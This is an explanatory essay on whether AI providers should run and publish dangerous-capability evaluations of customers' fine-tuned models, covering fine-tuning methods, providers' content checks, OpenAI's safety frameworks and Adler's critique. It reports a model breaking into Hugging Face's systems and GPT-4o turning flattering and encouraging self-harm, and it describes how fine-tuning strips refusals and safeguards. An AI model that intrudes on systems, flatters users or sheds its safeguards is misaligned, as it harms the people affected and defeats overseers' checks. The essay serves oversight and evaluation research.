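# Should AI providers publish dangerous-capability evaluations of fine-tuned models?

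## What fine-tuning changes and what the tests measure

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Businesses use it to fit a general-purpose model to one job, such as sorting support tickets or drafting letters in a house style. It spares them the cost of building a model from scratch, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts. The provider is the company that either runs the fine-tuning on its own servers or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, so that anyone can train them further.

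"Base model" here means the provider's released model, which a customer then fine-tunes. Engineers also use the term for a raw model without safety training, but the base models in this dispute have had safety training and refuse some requests. The customer's fine-tuned variant is a different model from the one the provider tested before release.

Fine-tuning can weaken the base model's refusals, and it may strengthen abilities that people could misuse. Dangerous-capability evaluations test how far a model could help cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some developers already run them on their own most advanced models. The dispute is over whether providers should also test fine-tuned variants and whether they should publish the results, and much of it depends on how fine-tuning changes a model.

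### How the training works

A firm that sells laboratory chemicals to schools and small workshops might want a model to draft replies to customers' questions. Customers might ask which grade of acetone they need for cleaning glassware, how long a buffer solution keeps, or whether a drum can go by ordinary freight.

The firm's simplest option is supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. The firm collects a few hundred old emails and the replies its best staff wrote. For each email, the training procedure compares the model's predicted reply with the real one and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, and it goes through the whole set repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), the model then replicates whatever features it finds in the pairs. These include features the firm wanted, such as a catalogue number in the first line, and any others the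 examples happen to share. If the staff never declined to answer a customer, the model can learn not to decline either.

For matters of taste, the firm can train the model on preferences by supplying pairs of replies to the same question and marking the better one in each pair. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, named after the usual method, gives the example of a user asking how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred reply gives the forecast with temperatures, and the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely relative to the rejected kind. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the model sticks to its earlier behavior, with lower values giving the new preferences more weight.

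In reinforcement fine-tuning, the firm writes a grader, a program that scores each reply, instead of supplying answers for the model to imitate. For every question, the training system samples several replies, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Our supplier might award half the marks for the right catalogue number and let a second model award the other half for the explanation. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends starting with only several dozen to a few hundred examples. It also states that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, because none of its sampled replies is good enough to reinforce. A sloppy grader may also give high scores to incorrect replies.

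### Who holds the weights

In hosted fine-tuning, the training happens on the provider's servers. The chemical supplier uploads its emails, the provider trains and stores the variant, and the supplier sends requests to it by name. The supplier never holds the weights. The provider can therefore inspect the training data, watch how customers use the variant, and block it or close the account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of usage rules among the measures a developer can take when access runs through its own servers.

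The host can also switch a variant off. OpenAI is doing so on a large scale, apparently for ordinary commercial reasons. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Variants already in use will stop working when their base models do, which for GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027. In practice, the power to revoke a variant belongs to the company running the server. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, set its own timetable and allows variants of GPT-4.1 to run for a year after training on that model ends (Microsoft, 2026).

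Hosted access has also covered a narrow range of models. For fine-tuning, OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists only GPT-4.1, its smaller versions, GPT-4o and o4-mini, all well behind the company's best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as its example of a model that customers can fine-tune, but GPT-5 is not on that list.

With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run or fine-tune the model on their own machines. The provider sees neither the training data nor the finished variant. It can ship filters with the model, but users can leave them off. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hugging Face, the main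 site for sharing models, can remove a harmful variant, which deters casual users, but it cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

Because developers cannrecall open weights after release, debate over them often focuses on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If the chemical supplier's variant is no more useful to a criminal than a dozen free models, its marginal risk is close to zero. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that a long series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each adds only a little.

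Many services fall between hosted and open. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) that it offers all three training methods, on its own machines, for models whose weights are already public, including gpt-oss-120b. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the start-up made the full weights of its first model, Inkling, free to download and also offered fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker. Such a host can examine a training job and refuse it, but the customer can then download the same weights and do the job elsewhere.

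### Three things that may change

Suppose the chemical supplier's variant gives better answers than the base model. The improvement has three possible reasons, with very different implications for safety.

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less. The base model may have refused to answer a teacher's question about storing a corrosive cleaner because the question sounded dangerous. After training on hundreds of emails in which staff simply answered questions, the variant answers it. It may also answer questions that the supplier would much rather it refused. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behavior, so this can happen without the customer intending it.

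The fine-tuned model may instead make better use of knowledge the base model already had. For example, the base model might have known the difference between technical-grade and analytical-grade acetone but explained it only after four paragraphs of general advice, and training might have taught it to give the recommendation first. OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning for "emphasizing knowledge already present in the model" and reinforcement fine-tuning for refining abilities the model partly has.

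Lastly, fine-tuning may add new knowledge or skill. The supplier's stock codes and delivery rules were never on the public internet, so a variant that gets them right without looking them up has learned them. OpenAI advises against supervised fine-tuning for this purpose and suggests letting the model consult documents instead. Casper and colleagues likewise point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the original training, on trillions of words and word fragments. But OpenAI's advice concerns what works well for a business with a modest dataset, so I would not rely on it too heavily to judge what a determined group could teach an open-weight model with far more data and computing time.

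A raw test score mixes all three. Suppose the supplier asks both models the same 100 chemistry questions (the numbers are invented). The base model declines 40, answers 60 and gets 48 right. The variant answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The score rises from 48 to 80, but each model answered correctly on 80% of the questions it attempted. The variant may know no more chemistry and have only stopped declining. But if the 40 questions the base model declined were the hard ones, the variant did improve at chemistry.

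Testing a version of the base model that rarely refuses would show how much of the gain comes from refusals. If it also scores 80, refusals explain the whole gain. If it scores 65, something else accounts for the other 15 points, and the next step is to try better prompts. If those raise the base model's score to 80, it already had the knowledge. If they don't, the fine-tuned variant may have learned something new, or the prompts may not have been good enough.

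### Two kinds of test

The same confusion between willingness and ability affects the safety tests. A content-policy check measures whether a model will produce forbidden kinds of text, not how useful that text would be to somebody planning harm. OpenAI, for example, checks each hosted variant in 13 categories, including hate, harassment and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the variant if too many of its answers fail in any category.

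A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to measure how useful a model would be to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, describes three common designs in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The least resource-intensive compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A more thorough design identifies the steps at which experts think an untrained attacker would get stuck, and tests whether the model could get that person past them. For example, evaluators may give the model virology troubleshooting questions and score it against the answers of medical professionals. The most realistic design is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, some with the model and some with ordinary resources only, and researchers compare how far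 they get. The Forum acknowledges that such trials take so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible, which is a problem for any proposal to run one for every fine-tuned variant.

To turn a measurement into a decision, a developer needs a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. One typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. "Passing" a dangerous-capability evaluation means staying below the threshold. A variant can pass either test and fail the other:

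| | Capability below the threshold | Capability above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the content-policy check** | The supplier's variant answers politely, declines forbidden requests, and would be little help to an attacker even if it didn't. | The variant declines every forbidden request in the check, but expert-level help lies behind the refusals. |
| **Fails the content-policy check** | The supplier trained on some ill-tempered emails, and the variant now insults customers. It has no dangerous skill. | The variant answers forbidden requests, and its answers would be of real use to an attacker. |

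The top right cell is the worrying one for a provider that runs only content-policy checks. The risk may not involve refusals at all. Patient, accurate help with a laboratory method looks much the same whether the reader is a teacher or a would-be poisoner, so a check for forbidden text may not flag it. The bottom left cell shows the opposite error. A failed content-policy check is a good reason to block a variant but poor evidence that the variant could help anyone build a weapon.

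A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capability from being misused, such as refusals, screening of training data, monitoring and account bans. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests the model without its safeguards to find out what it could do if misused. A post-mitigation evaluation tests it with the safeguards in place, which gives evidence about the residual misuse risk, the risk that remains despite them. Publishing a figure without saying which kind of evaluation it came from would be close to useless, because a model that refuses every question scores zero even if it could answer them once its refusals were removed.

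The quality of a pre-mitigation result also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. The Frontier Model Forum says testers should try about as hard as a realistic adversary would. It describes developers who keep "low-refusal" models for this purpose, sometimes with extra training in the capability being tested. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors who can fine-tune a model can also search for harmful abilities that do not appear in ordinary use.

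Providers can thus use fine-tuning to test a model, as well as test the models that fine-tuning produces. A provider that has fine-tuned its own base model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities may have a fair idea of what customers' variants could do, at least where the customers' fine-tuning only removes refusals or draws on knowledge the model already had. It knows much less about what a variant might learn from data the provider never used.

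The dispute therefore involves several decisions. Providers have to decide whether to test a model's willingness or its ability, and which safeguards to switch off. They also have to decide which variants to test, since every customer's is different and the provider of an open-weight model never sees most of them. Finally, someone has to decide who can read the results. They could be open to the public or only to a few outside reviewers bound by confidentiality. Alternatively, the provider could withhold them and publish an assurance argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptably low for a stated use.

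## What providers check and disclose now

OpenAI and Microsoft automatically test models that customers fine-tune on the companies' servers for compliance with content policies, and block those that fail. The results go to the customer. Neither company describes testing these models for their ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations earlier, on their own models before release, under safety policies they write themselves.

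Other companies, such as AWS and Thinking Machines, train open-weight models for customers and may check more or less than OpenAI and Microsoft do.

### From upload to release

Microsoft describes the longer sequence of checks. Suppose the chemical supplier fine-tunes GPT-4o on its emails through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as it stood in November 2025, Azure first screens the training data for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds anything above a set severity level, the fine-tuning job fails. The supplier gets a message naming the categories, isn't charged, and can correct the file and try again.

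Our supplier would probably pass these checks. The violence filter might conceivably flag an email that describes a customer's acid burns in detail, but no filter should flag one that explains how to purify a solvent, because none of the four categories concerns chemistry.

Azure then trains the variant and tests it before the supplier can use it. An automated system holds simulated conversations with the variant and checks its replies for the same four kinds of harm, an approach Microsoft also uses on base models. If harmful replies are too frequent, Azure blocks deployment, again tells the supplier which kinds of harm it found, and doesn't charge for the training.

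The test of the finished variant can catch problems that the data screen misses. Casper and colleagues cited experiments in which benign training data brought out harmful behavior, and a filter for harmful content would not flag such data. But the test covers only the same four categories, so a variant that now gives advice on toxic chemicals much more readily could pass both checks.

Customers cannot change the thresholds, and their custom Azure content filters do not affect the test. The evaluation runs in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the rest of their Azure service. Microsoft does not store the training data as part of the evaluation and logs only the final verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

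A business that uploads its correspondence will welcome this, since the data may contain trade secrets or personal details. But a pass-or-fail verdict leaves very little to disclose. Microsoft could use those logs to tell a regulator how many of last year's variants had passed, but not how close they had come to the limit or whether they were getting worse.

### OpenAI's 13 categories

On OpenAI's own service, the documented check comes after training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* mentions no screening of the training data, though OpenAI may well screen it without describing how. Once the job finishes, OpenAI tests the variant in 13 categories:

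| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| advice | Advice or guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| illicit | Instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting |
| propaganda | Praise of, or help for, an ideology where OpenAI's policies forbid it |
| hate | Hatred of people for their race, religion, disability or similar traits |
| hate/threatening | Hatred of that kind combined with violence or serious harm |
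| harassment/threatening | Harassment of anyone, combined with violence or serious harm |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it |
| self-harm/intent | Statements by a speaker who is harming themselves or means to |
| sexual | Sexually arousing content or promotion of sexual services |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury |
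| sensitive | Sensitive data that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| highly-sensitive | Highly sensitive data that breaks OpenAI's policies |

None of the 13 categories is named for biological, chemical or cyber capability. The closest is "illicit", which would presumably cover instructions for making a poison or breaking into a computer. But a failure in that category would show only that the variant gives forbidden instructions, not that the instructions would work.

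OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. It gives no figures for the thresholds or for the number of answers it tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much to infer from a pass. In a hypothetical test that asks 200 questions in the "illicit" category and allows ten bad answers, a base model that gave one bad answer and a fine-tuned variant that gave nine would both pass, although fine-tuning had made bad answers nine times as common.

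The customer can see the result in the record of the fine-tuning job, including the categories that failed. OpenAI suggests using it to decide where the training data needs work before trying again. Without this feedback, a supplier whose staff once sent an off-color joke would have to guess what to remove. OpenAI describes no way for anyone else outside OpenAI to see the result, including researchers, regulators and the people who will talk to the variant.

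OpenAI saves a copy of the variant, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data, and keeps the last three for the customer to use. It says it tests "the resulting model" but does not specify whether it tests each checkpoint. Customers can also fine-tune an existing variant further. A proposal to publish results for each variant would have to specify which of these models count.

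Ten examples are enough to start a fine-tuning job, and OpenAI recommends beginning with 50. A customer could prepare that much data in an afternoon, so customers can create variants much faster than anyone could run human trials on them.

OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations of the finished variant. The chemical supplier will check whether its variant gets the catalogue numbers right, but it doesn't have the staff or much reason to find out whether the variant could help a terrorist. OpenAI also plans to close its own evaluation dashboard and the related programming tools on November 30, 2026, and has directed customers to a product called Promptfoo.

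### Monitoring after release

After releasing a model, a host can monitor what people ask it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to sort requests by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to GPT-5.

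OpenAI can also act against a single user of a customer's product if the customer labels each request with a code that identifies the user. It may hold back a reply while it runs extra checks, or block that user. The blocks currently apply to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Life-science organizations that need a less restricted version can apply to a special access program.

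This monitoring addresses the dangers at issue much more directly than a test for hate or sexual content does. But OpenAI presents the classifiers as a measure for GPT-5 and later models, and the models on its fine-tuning list are all older. On that description, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 has to pass the content-policy check, but the biology and chemistry classifiers don't cover it. OpenAI may monitor older models in other ways, and it reserves the right to block any account whose activity violates its safety policies.

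The gap may be reasonable. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks, stated on April 15 that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. GPT-4o had been out for months by then, and the date in GPT-4.1's version name is April 14. If those base models were well below the danger level, screening their fine-tuned variants separately would add little, unless fine-tuning can raise their capabilities to that level.

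### What the public can see

For customers' variants, the public record is nearly empty:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening of training data** | None described | Four harm categories |
| **Test of the finished variant** | 13 content-policy categories | The same four harm categories, in simulated conversations |
| **Pass thresholds** | Set in advance, figures not published | Set in advance, figures not published |
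| **What the customer learns** | Result of the check, with any failed categories | Any failed categories |
| **Published dangerous-capability results for customers' variants** | None found | None found |

Disclosure about base models is far better. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing the findings of its severe-risk tests with each release of a frontier (most advanced) model. It named six releases for which it had already done so, including GPT-4o. Someone who wants to know what a fine-tuned GPT-4o might be able to do can therefore start with the findings for GPT-4o, but has to guess what the fine-tuning changed.

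Deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports, was also among the six. OpenAI elsewhere classes its deep-research models as "specialized variants" of its general ones, so there is at least one precedent for publishing dangerous-capability findings about a specialized variant. But OpenAI had trained that variant itself, knew what had gone into it and was launching it as a product, so a published report was a natural part of the launch. A host that trains a private variant for a chemical supplier has much less information about it and no public launch.

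A harder case is gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, a specialized model that OpenAI will shut down on February 1, 2027. OpenAI recommends that users move to the most capable cyber model available to them. When a model has been adapted for cybersecurity, readers would especially want to know how much the adaptation added to its capabilities. OpenAI can also retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, so a slow evaluation might not be ready until shortly before the model is retired.

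The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to publishing its findings for "major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each risk category and the reasons for its decision to release. If the model is above the "High" threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Because the framework doesn't define "major deployments", OpenAI decides whether a preview model with a narrow purpose qualifies.

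### OpenAI's exit from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI's checks will soon apply to very few models, because the company is closing the service in stages. OpenAI set out this timetable:

- On May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start.
- On July 2, 2026, so did organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to create new training jobs.
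- On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, and every variant made from them.

A GPT-4.1 variant trained just before the January deadline will therefore run for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement for all four, but by then customers will be unable to start self-serve fine-tuning jobs on it. In some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

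OpenAI gives no reason for the wind-down, and the short notice is weak evidence of a safety motive. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Its list shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it shows about the same for tts-1, a model that reads text aloud, and OpenAI cites no safety concern for any of them.

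From mid-January, Microsoft will be mostly responsible for fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's closed models, because it is keeping them in service for longer than OpenAI is. What is checked and recorded about those versions will then depend mostly on Azure, whose published procedure covers fewer categories than OpenAI's.

Customers who turn to open weights instead can have AWS train gpt-oss-120b or train it themselves. If they train it themselves, no host checks the model, and the public can learn about its dangerous capabilities only from the developer's tests before release or from outsiders who test it later.

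### How OpenAI's safety policy treats fine-tuning

OpenAI has published two versions of the policy that governs those pre-release tests, and they treat fine-tuning differently. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, required separate measurements of risk before and after mitigation.

OpenAI (2023) wanted its pre-mitigation tests to cover the "worst known case". It committed to testing its base models with carefully chosen prompts, and to testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". In cybersecurity, that would mean training a version of the model to attack computers and measuring how well it did. The reasoning was that fine-tuning might bring out abilities that prompts alone would miss. The commitment made no exception for models whose weights OpenAI would keep to itself.

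OpenAI also planned to repeat the evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI made the amount of testing effort depend on who would have access to the model. Its tests still aim to approximate what an adversary could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Fine-tuning is now an example of what testers might add, depending on the expected access: "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI followed that approach before it released gpt-oss. The text no longer requires OpenAI to test a version of a closed model trained for misuse, a change that Steven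 Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized.

Tests of the low-refusal version still cover variants that differ only in being more willing to answer. They are less informative about models that customers train on specialist data. The 2023 wording, by contrast, required OpenAI to try some similar training itself.

The 2025 rule is less clear about hosted fine-tuning. Customers of such a service don't hold the weights, so OpenAI's example doesn't cover them. But they can fine-tune, and under the rule testers should consider the expected level of access. In a more directly relevant passage, OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, if the change makes an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

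OpenAI can release a model above the High threshold only with a Safeguards Report, which explains how each safeguard reduces the risk and how well it works. If the report relies heavily on the model's refusals, and customers can then train the model in ways that weaken them, some variants may no longer have the safeguard the report describes. OpenAI would then have to assess the release again or rely on something else, such as monitoring.

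For a model below the threshold, the framework requires no such safeguards, so the only concern is that fine-tuning might raise it above the threshold. OpenAI writes in a footnote that if it fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below High, the result will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The footnote covers only models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, but the same reasoning would explain why OpenAI checks customers' variants only for content.

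The footnote makes sense for a model far below the threshold, but less so for one just below it. Suppose High begins at 70 on an invented test scale. A base model that scores 30 can improve a lot and stay below High, while one that scores 69 would reach it with a one-point gain, which is too small to call significant. The main text covers this case because the framework applies to any updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. However, someone still has to recognize that the chance is plausible, and the surest way to do that is to test the variant.

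OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A lower bound for the base model cannot show that a variant is below the threshold without some allowance for what fine-tuning might add, and the framework gives no figure for that allowance.

In a table of possible safeguards in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also suggests varying customers' access, including how much they can use a model and whether they can fine-tune it. A provider could then offer fine-tuning of its strongest models only to customers it trusts, or to nobody. OpenAI's list of models available for fine-tuning includes nothing as recent as GPT-5, which is consistent with this approach, though the company has not given it as the reason.

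In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to show its reports and decisions to its board and staff, with redactions, and to have qualified independent auditors check the evaluations. The 2025 version added a promise to publish findings for major deployments, but it says OpenAI will seek outside evaluation only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Neither version commits the company to testing customers' variants for dangerous capabilities or to publishing the results.

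### Changes in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. This framework covers a lower level of harm than the older *Preparedness Framework*, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

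The lower figure could matter for fine-tuned models, since a variant that helped somebody kill 60 people would fall well short of the older definition. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s rules on assessing and mitigating risk set no separate test for fine-tuned variants. OpenAI agrees to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. It also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that judgment wrong. Letting customers fine-tune the model on their own data looks like an obvious condition to include, although the framework does not name it.

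The new document left in place the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company suspected that a different model, the forthcoming Astra, had reached a critical level of cyber capability.

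OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed on September 1 that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. The April 2025 wording on fine-tuning is therefore the latest available, and it dates from when OpenAI had no model it considered capable of severe harm.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. It also mentions new safety cases, also called assurance arguments. Both reviews take place before release, so customers fine-tune a model that has already passed them.

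## The case for publishing capability tests of fine-tuned models

The public record on customers' variants is nearly empty, and some critics want providers to fill it. A provider would fine-tune its own model in the ways a skilled customer might, test the results for dangerous capabilities and publish what it found. The argument has four premises:

1. Customers can fine-tune a model to be more capable in some field than the version the provider tested.
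2. The model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.
3. Tests of the released model therefore understate what fine-tuning access permits.
4. Outsiders cannot judge whether the release was reasonable without results for fine-tuned versions.

The first two premises are empirical. The third follows from them if the provider tested the model with its refusals in place. If the provider tested a low-refusal version, as OpenAI's framework calls for, the results are too low only if fine-tuning also makes the model more capable. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1 when it is made against OpenAI.

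Premise 4 is about accountability. It includes a factual claim about what outsiders can find out for themselves, but it supports publication only if outsiders are entitled to judge a release.

### How well the premises hold up

Premise 2 has the best support. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that researchers in 2023 found cheap fine-tuning could weaken a commercial model's safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists defenses that include filtering training data, testing the finished variant and moderating its use. Stanford HAI concluded that the fine-tuning had removed guardrails and exposed behavior the model was already capable of, so premise 1 remains open.

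Evidence on premise 1 is harder to find, partly because developers have seldom reported looking for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published tests of seven developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. None of the seven reported fine-tuning a model for a particular dangerous field or task before testing it, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no relevant tests. The companies best placed to find out whether fine-tuning adds dangerous skill therefore either hadn't checked or hadn't published the results, though the missing results don't show that it adds any.

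METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) supports the accountability premise with a reason that doesn't depend on distrusting companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argues that the public has a right to know what models can do so that people can prepare. For example, if people know that an image generator without safeguards can produce a photorealistic picture of anything, they can be suitably suspicious of pictures. METR was writing about models that companies use internally, but the same reasoning applies to abilities that appear only after fine-tuning.

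A less charitable reason to publish is that AI providers might manipulate or hide test results, as companies in other industries have. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests and that Merck for five years obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. Those cases are a good argument for outside scrutiny, but they don't settle whether it should come from the public or from a regulator.

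Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as resting on developers' voluntary work with outside evaluators. In the same article, Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, pointed out that most people encounter AI through banks, news organizations and other companies that deploy it. Some of those companies will be using fine-tuned variants. OpenAI accepts part of the accountability premise in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which gives transparency and protection against blind spots as reasons to invite outside assessors.

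Still, premise 4 is too strong in saying that outsiders "cannot judge" a release. For the 2023 finding, researchers judged a fine-tuned commercial model by buying access and testing it, and anyone with enough skill and hardware can test a model with open weights. But outsiders can run these tests only after release, which is too late to stop an open-weight model from spreading. They also have to pay for work the provider may already have done. A more defensible premise would be that outsiders cannot judge a release in time, or at reasonable cost, without the provider's results.

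### Adler's case for testing the most capable versions

Steven Adler led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI before becoming an independent writer on AI safety, according to his Lawfare author page. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), he argues that companies don't test the versions that matter most. These are "task-specific" versions, which a company trains to show how far it can push a model on one dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon. Adler says companies that don't test these versions are underestimating the risks their models could pose.

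When Adler wrote, only OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models. He called its vision "truly laudable and great", but after reviewing the public reports, he couldn't tell whether the company was keeping its commitment. He thinks every leading AI company should test this way, and he suggests intermediate improvements for those that can't or won't.

Adler's post is mainly about testing, but his difficulty with the reports is a good argument for publication. He had run this kind of test at OpenAI and knew what to look for, yet he couldn't tell from outside whether the company was keeping a public promise. A journalist or a legislator has little chance of finding out.

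Adler's proposal also lets a provider publish results without exposing any customer's business, because the provider trains the task-specific version on data it chooses itself. If providers published results for customers' variants instead, the chemical supplier would not want its provider to describe a model trained on the supplier's private emails.

In a comment on the post, Daniel recalled warning in 2022, when his team was getting the agenda of dangerous-capability testing started, that it would all be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. His colleagues agreed and said they would get there. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad that they hadn't. A half-hearted test could do harm if a low score reassured people who would otherwise have stayed cautious.

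Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it. People later fine-tune the model and build scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and scaffolding increasingly determines what the model can do. Adler agreed that scaffolding matters and that the most capable version generally comes later. But he replied that companies sometimes already have in-house versions specialized for a field, and don't seem to test those either. He thought it reasonable to expect that some would outperform the general model.

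The objection refutes the literal title of Adler's post, since nobody can test a version that doesn't exist, but it is much weaker against the narrower demand in his reply. A company that has built a specialized cyber model, as OpenAI has, doesn't need to guess what one might look like. The commenter's point is also a reason to date published scores and repeat the tests, because results from release day will become less informative as scaffolding improves.

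In April 2025 OpenAI loosened the commitment Adler had praised, and he wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). He also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and noted that the update had probably taken a lot of work that nobody strictly required.

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, which customers can fine-tune, without a safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. Anyone estimating what a fine-tuned version could do therefore had no safety report even on the base model.

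There is some later evidence that OpenAI followed through. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could, to help determine whether a malicious actor could fine-tune it past OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI required each recommendation to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. This answers part of Adler's doubt for a model with open weights, but provides no evidence about the closed models that OpenAI's customers fine-tune.

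### Results with and without safeguards

A provider willing to publish must still decide what to measure. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, March 2025) argues for publishing the results of tests run both before and after safety mitigations are applied. The paper, by researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI, includes a small demonstration on four models.

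The researchers had no access to the companies' pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability from the released models' scores on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions are mild enough that models almost never refuse them, so a released model's score gives a rough minimum for its chemistry knowledge. To measure compliance, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like a real attacker's. They kept the 39 requests that an automatic filter classed as unsafe and used another automated system to judge whether each model complied.

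| Model | Chemistry score | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

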